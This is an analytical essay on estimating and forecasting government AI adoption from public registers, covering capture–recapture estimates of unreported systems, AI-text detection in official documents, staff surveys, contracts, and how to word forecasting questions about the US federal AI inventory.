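US agencies describe many of their computer systems in documents unrelated to AI policy. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires an agency to publish a "system of records notice" when it collects personal information under certain conditions. The notice explains what records the agency keeps, about whom and why, and who outside the agency will see them (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026, *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice*). Agencies also need OMB's approval before asking ten or more members of the public the same questions, and their requests are public.

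Lurie, Fauser and colleagues compared the US inventory with both kinds of document in *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026). According to Das and colleagues, the comparison was difficult because systems have no lasting identifiers, the sources describe them at different levels of detail, and the inventory comes out only once a year. The difference in detail is probably the hardest problem to deal with. If one privacy notice covers a database that five AI tools use, and the inventory has one matching entry, the agency may have left out the other four tools or described all five together.

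Privacy notices are also a check on only part of the inventory. Agencies reported using personal information in fewer than a quarter of the 2025 entries for which they had to answer that question. An agency that adds a machine-learning model to an old database may not mention the model in the database's privacy notice.

The comparison is therefore more useful when it starts with notices that describe AI in use and checks whether each system appears in the inventory. If 28 out of 40 such systems had an entry (invented numbers), the estimated reporting rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 84%. To separate real growth from better reporting, though, an analyst needs the change in that rate between two releases. Reliably detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 notices for each release, and there may not be that many that mention AI.

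The documents are free, and most of the work is in matching them to the registers. 18F, a federal technology team, built a dashboard for searching the privacy notices. The government has since cut the team, so recent notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, are worth checking too. This comparison will probably make agencies' reporting look more complete than it is, because officials already know about systems that have been through a privacy review.

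### Estimating a total from two lists

Searching for AI uses outside the inventories gives a minimum count of the uses they omit. In *Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, Coglianese and Fu (2023) recorded 592 uses from agencies' inventories, then found 122 more by searching the web and 39 in law reviews and journals. If all 161 additional uses belonged in an inventory, agencies had reported at most 79% of their uses.

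The 592 may include some duplicates, because Coglianese and Fu added 45 Energy Department uses from one inventory to 117 from another. But removing all 45 would only lower the 79% to 77%. A bigger problem is that they report how many new uses their searches found, but not how many uses the searches found that were already in an inventory. An analyst needs that overlap to estimate how many uses appear in neither the inventories nor the search results.

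The method is called capture–recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For two lists of AI systems, the formula is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of systems on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose a register has 60 systems, an independent list has 50, and they share 20. The register contains 20 of the 50 systems on the other list, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all systems, the total is 60 / 0.4 = 150. The two lists together contain 90 different systems, so about 60 would be on neither. Allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from about 110 to 185.

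The formula assumes that both lists draw on the same population, that the analyst finds every match, and that being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. The last assumption is usually false. An airport facial recognition system attracts journalists, lawyers and auditors, so it tends to be on every list, while a tool that sorts invoices may be on none. This inflates m and makes the estimate too low.

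The same invented lists can show how large this error might be. Suppose there are really 430 systems, of which 40 are prominent.

| | Real systems | Register | Second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 40 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Obscure | 390 | 30 | 26 | 2 |
| All | 430 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

The formula gives the right answers, 40 and 390, when applied to each of the first two rows, but it gives 150 for the bottom row, barely a third of the true total. So it helps to split the lists by prominence, for example by whether a system has appeared in the news. However, the estimate for obscure systems depends on only two matches, and a third match would cut it from 390 to 260.

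Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst recognises only 15 of the 20 shared systems, perhaps because agencies use different names for them, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. There's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Das and Guha compared national registers with the European repository. They did not estimate totals, but their counts are enough to apply the formula.

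| Country | National register | European repository | Confirmed matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 240 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 560 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,000 |

Only the Norwegian estimate is believable as it stands. It implies that the national register contains about 74% of the country's public-sector AI. That figure is probably too high, because some kinds of project were more likely than others to be on both lists. Among the Norwegian records in the European repository, 69% of those that matched the national register were pilots, compared with 35% of those that did not. The people compiling one list may also have used the other as a source, in which case the two lists would not be independent.

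The Dutch estimate is absurd. The two lists describe different populations, since the Dutch register covers algorithms in general, whereas Das and Guha kept only records from the European repository in which AI was the main technology. They probably also missed some matches, which would inflate both the Dutch and UK estimates. Two more matches would lower the UK estimate to about 2,200, and two fewer would raise it to about 4,500. For the United States, they had only ten records from another source. Only one matched the inventory, so the formula would give 36,000 uses.

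Capture–recapture is more promising for estimating growth than for estimating totals. If the estimate is half the true number in both years, the growth rate will still be right. But this works only if the estimate is off by the same proportion each year, and a change in the reporting rules could easily alter that proportion.

### AI writing in published documents

Lists of AI systems cannot show how much people use them. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for direct traces of use by testing whether a language model had written parts of government documents. They collected 3,068 documents from four US and six Chinese sources, taking up to 100 per source in each of four periods (2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026). They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into passages and calculates the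 fraction that appears to be AI-written.

The 2021 documents provide a baseline because chatbots were not yet widely available. Nine of the ten sources had an average of 0% that year, and the other had 1%. By 2026 the average was 7% for the Chinese sources, with a 95% interval of 2% to 12%, and 5% for the US sources, with an interval of 1% to 11%. These averages weight each source equally and hide large differences between sources.

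| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval for 2026 | Documents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper | 1% | 16% | 14% | 9–21% | 100 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2% | 7% | 13% | 7–19% | 100 |
| Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology | 3% | 4% | 11% | 2–21% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 1% | 4% | 10% | 4–17% | 35 |
| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 0% | 4% | 8% | 0–20% | 13 |
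| Federal Register documents on AI | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0–3% | 86 |
| White House science office news | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0% | 5 |

Only the first four had a statistically significant signal in 2026. The other three Chinese sources, all collections of policy documents and commentary on AI from the central government's website, were at 1% or below.

Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the US sources closest to AI policy, the White House science office and the Federal Register, show no sign of AI text. The White House result is weak evidence because it rests on five documents from 2026. Even if a third of the office's documents contained AI text, a sample of five would include none of them about 13% of the time. The interval of 0–0% looks precise only because all five documents scored zero.

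The Federal Register result is firmer, but it may reflect the type of document more than the amount of AI use. Legal notices follow set wording, and officials could use AI to research or summarise a notice without leaving a trace in its text. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite informal work that found signs of AI in companies' prepared remarks for earnings calls but little in their filings with the US securities regulator.

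The two US sources with the highest scores both belong to the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory. The method's main advantage is that outsiders can apply it to bodies that disclose nothing. But serving officers and defence researchers write most of *Military Review*, and some may have used personal chatbot accounts, so an AI-written article is only weak evidence that the Army had adopted AI.

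Detectors can also perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and paraphrasing or deliberate evasion can defeat them. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that independent testing of Pangram in Chinese is limited, so the gap between the two countries is not reliable evidence of a real difference, especially as the intervals overlap almost entirely.

Pangram's maker also helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose this and say they chose Pangram because independent evaluations rated it the best commercial detector. The 2021 baseline is somewhat reassuring, since a detector that mistook ordinary bureaucratic prose for AI text would have done so in 2021 too. But the baseline can't show how much AI text the detector misses, or whether it now flags writing by people who have picked up a chatbot's style. Running the same documents through another company's detector would be an easy way to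 test the result.

The method is cheap enough to repeat every month on a fixed set of sources, as Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend. To check the US inventory, an analyst would need documents from civilian agencies, such as press releases and reports. The analyst would learn most by comparing agencies that say they use commercial AI for drafting with agencies that say they don't. If AI text rose equally in both groups, the second group would probably have unreported tools or staff using their own.

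### Staff surveys, licences and usage

Licence counts, usage logs and staff surveys measure the depth of AI use more directly than registers do, but they can produce very different adoption rates for the same agency. An agency with 20,000 employees might have bought 12,000 chatbot licences, while 5,000 employees used the chatbot last week and 1,000 used it every day. Its adoption rate would be 60%, 25% or 5%, depending on which number it published.

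The best-known US figure comes from OMB's Eric Ueland, who said, according to FedScoop, that more than three quarters of the CFO Act agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That is at least 19 of the 24 agencies, which would mean at least 190,000 employees had access to a chatbot.

That share is surprisingly high, because several of the 24, such as the National Science Foundation and the Office of Personnel Management, have far fewer than 10,000 employees in total. Either nearly every agency big enough to meet the threshold has met it, or the figure counts contractors or leaves some agencies out. The measure can hardly rise further, so it will be useless for tracking adoption after 2025. The number of employees who use a chatbot each week would be much more informative.

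Agencies can easily get weekly usage figures from a supplier's logs, but outsiders usually can't. The logs also omit use through personal accounts, and if a chatbot opens automatically with other software, they may include people who never meant to use it.

A staff survey can cover personal accounts and ask what people use AI for. It costs more, and people who like AI may be more willing to answer. If 30% of staff reply and 60% of them use AI weekly, but only 40% of the others do, the survey result is 60% while the true share is 46%. Staff who are unsure whether the rules allow AI may also hide their use. The wording has to stay the same from year to year, and it is better to ask about the past week than whether someone has "ever" used AI, because the share who have ever used it can hardly fall.

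Staff cuts can distort any of these percentages. If 10,000 of an agency's 40,000 employees use AI, the share is 25%. If the agency then loses 8,000 people who did not use it, the share rises to 31% even with no new users. Because the federal government cut its workforce heavily in 2025, analysts should look at the number of users as well as the share.

### Contracts and job listings

Contracts can reveal AI that an agency left out of its register, and they usually have a date and a price. The Small Business Administration's Palantir pilot, for example, appeared in a contract before it appeared in any inventory. Contracts can also provide evidence about organisations with no register. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a collection of Chinese military procurement records from the second half of 2025 that explicitly call for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

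However, contracts miss AI that agencies build themselves. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses in the 2025 inventory for which agencies gave the information. The other 28% were developed entirely in-house. Among uses not yet deployed, the split was roughly even. These percentages come from the inventory, so they cannot independently verify it, but they suggest that contract searches would miss more than a quarter of deployed uses and about half of those not yet deployed.

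Spending is also a poor guide to how much agencies use AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. An agency could therefore give its entire staff a chatbot and record only $1 of spending. Suppliers also add AI features to software that agencies already have, so there is no new contract to find. And a contract that mentions AI may be for something else, since suppliers have an incentive to put the term in their proposals.

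Contracts are more useful for measuring changes in scope. An analyst can judge the same sample of AI contracts under both the 2024 and 2025 inventory rules, so that any difference comes from the rules. Suppose 48 of 100 contracts are in scope under the 2024 rules and 60 under the 2025 rules (invented numbers). The new rules would then increase the number in scope by 25%. Dividing 1.69, for the inventory's reported growth of 69%, by 1.25 would leave growth of 35%. The sample would still lack in-house research, which the new wording affected most, so an analyst should treat NASA and the Energy Department separately.

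Job listings are easier to collect, and Brookings used them to study the government's capacity to adopt AI. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs that agencies had advertised since 2016, just over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI. Their share grew from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, and the number per year rose by 73% between 2021 and 2024. That number fell in 2025, along with overall federal hiring, while the inventory kept growing.

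The inventory's growth could be real even though job listings fell. An agency can buy a chatbot without hiring anyone to build it, and a hiring freeze reduces listings regardless of the agency's view of AI. Listings are probably weak evidence of how many employees use AI, but better evidence of whether agencies can develop and supervise their own systems.

### Which check corrects which factor

The table matches each check to the factors of the identity set out earlier: real AI systems, share in scope, reporting rate and entries per system.

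| Check | Factor it helps correct | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices and information requests | Reporting rate; entries per system, if several entries share one notice | Free documents, slow matching | Misses AI that uses no personal information |
| Two-list estimate | Real systems within the lists' scope; reporting rate | A second list and careful matching | Too low if both lists favour prominent systems; too high if matches are missed |
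| AI text in documents | None; measures depth of use in writing | Low | Detector errors; personal accounts |
| Staff surveys | None; measure depth, and can reveal tools outside the scope | High | Who chooses to reply |
| Licences and usage logs | None; measure access and depth | Low for agencies, often impossible for outsiders | Licences overstate use; logs miss personal accounts |
| Contracts | Share in scope; reporting rate; entries per system, if one purchase has several entries | Moderate, mostly reading | Misses in-house AI and features added to existing software |

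Three of the six checks don't correct any factor in the identity, because it counts systems and has no term for how much people use them. Use can therefore grow quickly while the number of register entries stays flat. Suppose an agency offers a chatbot to 1,000 employees, who each use it twice a week. A year later, 20,000 employees each use it ten times a week. Weekly uses have risen from 2,000 to 200,000, but every term in the identity is unchanged because there is still only one system.

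Under OMB's rules for 2025, the agency in this example could even tick the same boxes in its commercial file both years and add nothing to the main inventory.

The number of entries in a register can fall while AI use grows. If an agency replaces ten small tools for searching documents with one general assistant, the register will eventually have nine fewer entries, although more people may be searching with AI than before. An analyst who sees the count level off should therefore look at weekly users before concluding that adoption has slowed.

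## Using register data in an adoption forecast

The simplest way to forecast from the US inventory is to assume that last year's growth will repeat. The result then depends almost entirely on the growth rate the forecaster picks. At a constant annual growth rate g, a total doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The following projections start from the 3,611 entries in the 2025 release.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | 2026 total | 2028 total |
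|---|---|---|---|
| 105% (first 2024 count) | 11.5 months | 7,400 | 31,300 |
| 69% (revised 2024 count) | 16 months | 6,100 | 17,500 |
| 51% (without NASA) | 20 months | 5,400 | 12,300 |
| 40% (without NASA and Energy) | 25 months | 5,000 | 9,900 |

The 105% rate is wrong because it counts the Justice Department's late inventory as growth. The other three rates describe the past fairly but make poor forecasts. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mostly by changing what it reported, which it can't do again. Even the 51% projection applies a rate that excludes NASA to a total that includes it. Holding NASA at 425 entries would lower that projection from 5,400 to 5,200.

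All these figures also include planned uses of AI. By the rough estimate given earlier, deployed entries grew about 11% between the two releases, and at that rate they would take six and a half years to double. A forecaster can therefore use the same public files to get any doubling time from under a year to over six years.

### Why an S-curve doesn't help

Adoption usually slows as a technology approaches its ceiling, and a logistic curve can represent this slowdown. The curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the speed and the midpoint), but the inventory has only three annual totals (710, 2,133 and 3,611). The curve can therefore pass exactly through all three points, which leaves no data to test the fit.

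The estimated ceiling is about 4,390 entries, which would mean that federal AI adoption is already 82% complete. But late reporting by agencies can change this result greatly. Using the first 2024 count of 1,757, which lacked four late agencies, instead of the revised total raises the ceiling to about 8,280. If agencies had entered about 1,600 uses in 2024, a quarter fewer than they did, the three points would fit steady exponential growth with no ceiling, which would suggest that adoption has barely started.

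Better reporting can also produce an S-curve without any new AI. Suppose a government has the same 2,000 AI systems for five years, and the share it reports rises from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. The register would show 100, 360, 1,000, 1,640 and 1,900 entries. A logistic curve fits these numbers almost exactly, with a ceiling of 2,000, the number of systems that existed all along. The growth in the middle years looks like rapid adoption, but it comes from officials finding systems they already had.

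More releases alone would not show whether growth in the register reflects compliance or adoption, because both can produce a curve of the same shape. Start dates can help separate the two, as described earlier.

### A procedure that avoids these problems

1. Choose one quantity from one file, such as deployed entries in the main US file, and write down the rules that applied to it.
2. Forecast breadth, depth and reporting separately. They can move in opposite directions, and a single number hides this.
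3. Carry existing entries forward using conversion, survival and retirement rates, then add an estimate for entries that are new to the inventory.
4. Put a prior on the reporting rate, meaning a range of plausible values chosen before seeing the new release. The change in the rate matters more than its level.
5. Give a range, with a wider one in case the rules change.
6. Revise the forecast when new guidance appears, and afterwards check each component against the release.

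The number of agencies with entries, which measures breadth, was 41 in both 2024 and 2025, although at least nine agencies joined and at least nine left. A forecast of about 41 again, give or take five, seems reasonable. Forecasting depth requires the staff surveys or usage logs described in the previous section, because register entries don't record how often people use a chatbot.

### Forecasting deployed US uses in 2026

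The quantity to forecast is the number of deployed entries in the main file of the 2026 release, assuming that OMB keeps its 2025 rules. A forecaster can make a first estimate of how many existing entries will be in service a year later by applying the rates from the uses that Das and colleagues matched.

| Stage in 2025 | Entries | Share deployed a year later | Expected deployed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
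| Deployed | 1,040 | 77.1% | 801 |
| Pilot | 440 | 29.8% | 131 |
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 13.8% | 204 |
| Total | 2,959 | | 1,137 |

(The rows add up to 1,136 because of rounding.) Retired entries are left out, since few come back.

The next step is to add new entries, which can easily count the same system twice. The 2025 release has 461 deployed entries with no match in 2024, but some of these are older systems under new names. A forecaster who carries every existing entry forward and then adds all 461 would count each renamed system under both its old name and its new one.

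The solution is to make the same assumption about missed matches when estimating both continuing and new uses. The 1,332 matched uses were 62% of the 2024 release. If the matching missed another 290, as the unmatched retired entries suggest, 76% of the release continued. About 43% of continuing uses were deployed in 2025. Applying that share to the 290 missed matches implies that around 126 of the 461 deployed entries counted as new were not new. The table assumes that as many new deployed entries arrive in 2026 as in 2025.

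| Unmatched 2024 entries that really continued | Existing entries deployed in 2026 | New deployed entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 710 | 461 | 1,171 |
| About 290 | 865 | 335 | 1,200 |
| All 801 | 1,137 | 113 | 1,250 |

The total hardly depends on how good the matching was, because an entry that the forecaster doesn't count as continuing goes into the estimate of new entries instead. This is reassuring, as nobody knows how many matches were missed. The reasoning assumes that unmatched entries had roughly the same mix of stages as matched ones.

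The remaining 338 entries have no usable stage. If agencies filled in every stage and these entries followed the same pattern as the others, they would add about 100 deployed uses. Agencies have filled in blanks unevenly, so 50 is a sensible guess. The central forecast is then 1,250 deployed entries, up 20% from 1,040.

The range has to come from judgement, because there is only one pair of releases to calculate the rates from. If survival turned out ten percentage points higher or lower, the total would move by about 80. The estimate for the blanks could be off by 50 either way. The number of new entries is the biggest uncertainty and could move the total by about 150. It could be as low as 200 if agencies were mostly catching up in 2025, or 500 if the administration's push for AI is working.

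If these errors are independent, they combine to about 180 (the square root of the sum of their squares), not 280. That gives a range of 1,070 to 1,430, with perhaps an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. If the headline growth of 69% repeated, the figure would be 1,760, well above this range.

But OMB has changed its instructions in almost every round, so 900 to 1,600 is a more realistic range for a forecast that has to hold under any new rules. Once the 2026 guidance is available, the forecaster can replace this range with a specific correction. For example, Government Executive found 102 entries that use some version of Copilot. If OMB made agencies move them all to the commercial file, the forecast should fall by the number of those entries that are deployed.

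**From entries to deployed systems.** The 50 entries that come from filling in blanks reflect better reporting rather than more AI use. Without them, the forecast is 1,200 entries, or growth of 15%. Suppose agencies reported 65% of their deployed, in-scope AI systems in 2025 and will report 70% in 2026. These rates are guesses, but they are consistent with Coglianese and Fu's finding that agencies had reported at most 79% of known uses a few years earlier. If each system has one entry, the number of deployed systems rises from 1,600 to about 1,710, or 7%.

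If the reporting rate stayed the same, real growth would be 15%, whatever the rate was. If the rate rose by about 15%, for example from 65% to 75%, real growth would be about zero. So a forecaster who knew that the 2026 file would have exactly 1,250 deployed entries still could not tell whether the government's deployed AI had grown.

### Wording a question that resolves on a register

Forecasting questions need an answer that everyone will accept, but even an official, public register can support different answers depending on when it is checked and how blanks are counted. "Will the 2024 inventory have more than 2,000 entries?" would have resolved "no" on 17 December 2024 and "yes" on 23 January 2025. "Will more than 1,500 uses be deployed or in pilot in 2025?" would resolve "no" if blanks don't count (1,480) and "yes" if the resolver subtracts planned and retired uses from the total (1,818).

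A better question would be:

> How many rows in the main use case file of OMB's consolidated 2026 inventory will have the stage "deployed", 90 days after OMB first posts that file?

The ninety-day period gives late agencies time to report. The question's rules should state that duplicate entries count, but entries with a blank stage and entries in the separate commercial file do not. The rules should also provide for cancelling the question if OMB has not posted a file by the end of 2027 or no longer asks agencies to report a stage. The 2025 consolidated file is dated mid-April, so a question that closes in January could easily expire without an answer.

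Public forecasting questions that resolve on any of the three registers are hard to find, but a warning about a different kind of question is relevant. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity". The question defines parity by performance on exams in maths, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this definition makes the question easy to resolve but nearly useless for predicting AI's effects.

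A forecast question about register entries can have a clear answer that mostly reflects paperwork. One remedy is to also ask related questions, such as whether OMB will change the research exclusion, or how many of the new deployed entries will have start dates after the previous deadline. A forecaster who gets the total right but the related questions wrong was probably lucky.

The 2026 release may also show what share of the deployed uses in the 2025 file are still deployed. The 2025 file has identifiers for 2,907 of its entries. If agencies keep those identifiers and OMB publishes them, anyone could link the two files without the matching work that the 2024 file required.

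### Do low counts mean slow adoption?

Two essays from spring 2025 argued that AI was spreading slowly, but neither relied on low inventory counts.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, which could leave it unable to respond to emergencies that AI causes. It cites the shortage of AI jobs in government, surveys of public-sector staff and officials' own complaints. However, it also cites the inventory as a sign that adoption was picking up, since disclosed use cases more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. A footnote sensibly cautions that agencies were only testing some of these uses and that many were not sophisticated. It doesn't mention that agencies were also reporting more completely, which is the bigger problem with using the doubling as evidence.

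Some of Forethought's evidence that government lags in adopting AI is also weak. In a late-2024 survey by Amazon's cloud business, 12% of 839 public-sector IT decision-makers said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Forethought compares this with a national survey in which 28% of adults used generative AI for work. But the first figure is about organisations and the second is about people. The private sector had a similar gap between these two measures at about the same time. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), 35% to 40% of US workers used AI in their jobs, while the main business survey put adoption at 5% to 7% of firms. So the comparison can't show that government was behind.

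The job listings are better evidence because they use the same measure for both sectors. AI's share of private-sector listings rose from 0.5% in 2017 to 2% in 2023, while in the public sector it stayed near 0.25%. However, listings can miss adoption, since an agency can buy a chatbot without hiring an AI specialist.

Forethought also points out that the Defense Department accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts by August 2023. The inventory excludes that department, so it can't measure adoption in the part of government that spends the most on AI.

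Forethought expected the gap to widen, but said it might not if adoption became a top national priority. That same month, OMB ordered agencies to accelerate their use of AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised Forethought for saying too little about the dangers of adopting AI faster, which is a separate question from whether adoption is slow.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that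 most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old.

They also want adoption measured by how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Adoption seems much faster by the first measure than by the second. Neither number is wrong, and a forecaster should predict both.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They note that ChatGPT's "thinking" models had been available for nearly a year, yet fewer than one user in a hundred chose them on a typical day. Likewise, a register entry marked as deployed shows that an agency has made a tool available, but not how widely people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, who disputes their account of diffusion. They think he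 mostly talks past them, and they call for better measurement of the present because the two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

A low count in a register is only weak evidence of slow adoption, because poor reporting can also produce one. The UK's early records, for instance, were scarce because reporting was slow, not because the government had little AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks slow and fast adoption are equally likely, and expects a low count 80% of the time if adoption is slow and 70% of the time if it is fast but poorly reported. Seeing a low count should then raise the probability of slow adoption only from 50% to 53%.

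The outcomes of individual projects are better evidence because they don't depend on how many other projects agencies left out. If the rates in the matched US data stayed constant, 41% of uses in pre-deployment and 59% of pilots would eventually go into service. The average pre-deployment use would be deployed or retired after about two and a half years. This calculation leaves out uses whose later stage is unknown. These results support the view that organisations adopt purpose-built AI slowly, though this takes years, not decades.

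*Lab vs. Life*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, identifies the length of each wave of deployment as an important question. If AI has to be widely used before the next advance can build on it, slow deployment would slow AI progress too. The two and a half years are a rough estimate of one part of a wave in one unusually cautious organisation, and exclude the time staff take to change their habits after a tool goes live.

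The inventory also modestly supports the idea that new methods reach safer work first. Das and colleagues found that generative AI made up 58% of the 2025 IT entries and about the same share of human resources entries, while older machine learning made up 70% of science entries. But agencies may just have chosen the right tool for each job. Generative AI is good at writing code and answering staff questions, and a scientist classifying satellite data may have no use for it.

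Office chatbots, by contrast, became available quickly by government standards. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, most large agencies had made one available to thousands of employees. The best reading is that access to general-purpose AI spread quickly, purpose-built AI is spreading slowly through agencies, and nobody outside government knows how much either is used.

### What government data say about the wider economy

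Surveys of US businesses have had a very similar measurement problem, which is better documented. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

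In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any" business function, and measured adoption jumped to 17.3%, according to EIG, a think tank. Most of the newly counted users had probably been using AI all along for marketing, accounts or administration. Joining the series from before and after the change would make it look as if adoption had risen by 73% in about two months and was doubling every two and a half months.

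The old wording had misled researchers in the opposite direction. The St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers took the low rates as evidence that firms were adopting AI slowly, but concludes that the gap between firms' and workers' adoption rates was mostly a measurement effect. This is the closest parallel to inferring slow adoption from a short register.

The break is also hard to repair. Multiplying the old series by 1.73 would make the two halves meet, but the right multiplier may have changed over time. In European data used by the St. Louis Fed, five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it for production. That ratio predicted 34% for the US in early 2025, when 7% of firms used AI for production. The new question found half that share. Ramp (2026), a company that tracks business spending, reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it meant starting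 the series again. Asking both questions for a few months would have solved the problem. OMB could similarly have agencies mark which entries would have qualified under the previous year's rules.

On the new wording, adoption has kept rising, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is 42% growth in under eleven months, or a doubling time of about 21 months. On the old wording, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found 68% growth in the year to September 2025, almost the same as the inventory's 69%. The match is a coincidence, since Allen's figure is growth in a share of firms, which can't exceed 100%, and the inventory's is growth in a count of purposes, which has no limit.

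The level of adoption depends even more on the question. All these figures come from around the same time.

| Measure | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% | EIG |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17% | EIG |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses with AI adoption on Ramp's measure | December 2025 | 47% | Ramp |
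| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Firm size explains part of the spread. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put adoption at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reported that this figure had reached nearly 41% by October.

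Federal departments are huge employers, so the fair comparison is with large firms rather than all firms. All 13 large agencies have entries in the inventory, while 41% of large firms count as AI users. But an agency can have an entry for a project it has not started, whereas a firm counts only if it has used AI in the past two weeks, so these data do not establish that either sector is ahead.

The breadth of AI use also differs from its depth among businesses. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A government that reported the same two numbers would give a much better picture of its AI use than any of the three registers does.

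Government data are a poor guide to how fast businesses are adopting AI, because agencies face security approvals, public records laws and a budget process that most firms don't. But the inventory adds the history of individual projects. Business surveys can show that a firm started using AI, but not how many of its pilots failed. Castellacci argues that researchers should study AI applications instead of firms, because one firm may have many applications of very different kinds. For large, cautious organisations such as hospitals or banks, the federal conversion rates are a useful starting point if a forecaster has nothing better.

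The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, a question OMB should copy. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and by the end of June actual adoption was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Plans in the inventory have no dates, which is one reason so few become deployed uses on schedule.

A change in terminology may cause another break in both sources. Willison reports that the September 2026 executive order on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, has affected the Census Bureau. A business that uses a chatbot for invoices might well say yes to a question about AI and no to one about super intelligence. If OMB uses the new term in its next inventory, some officials could likewise leave out systems they would have listed as AI.

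### Forecasting with old data

In early December 2026, the latest US inventory still describes the AI that agencies reported about a year ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and counts a length as within reach if the AI succeeds half the time. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year and more than doubles in four months, the time between the agencies' 2025 deadline and OMB's consolidated file.

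Budgets add a longer delay. Brookings notes that agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, and that a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. The length of tasks AI can handle doubles five times in eighteen months, so by the time the fiscal year starts, AI could handle tasks 32 times as long as when planning began.

How much this matters for a forecast depends on who is right about diffusion. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better models don't make agencies change their routines much faster, and year-old conversion rates will still be roughly correct. If capable AI agents make it much easier to build and install new tools, those rates will be too low. A forecaster can allow for that possibility by raising the upper end of the range for new entries, as the forecast above does, and by watching the Census survey, which has new results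 every two weeks.

The inventory could also completely miss changes in what a tool can do and how staff use it. A 2024 entry for a chatbot that drafts text may keep the same title, stage and description in 2026, even if the supplier has replaced the model behind it several times and staff now give it work that used to take them a day.
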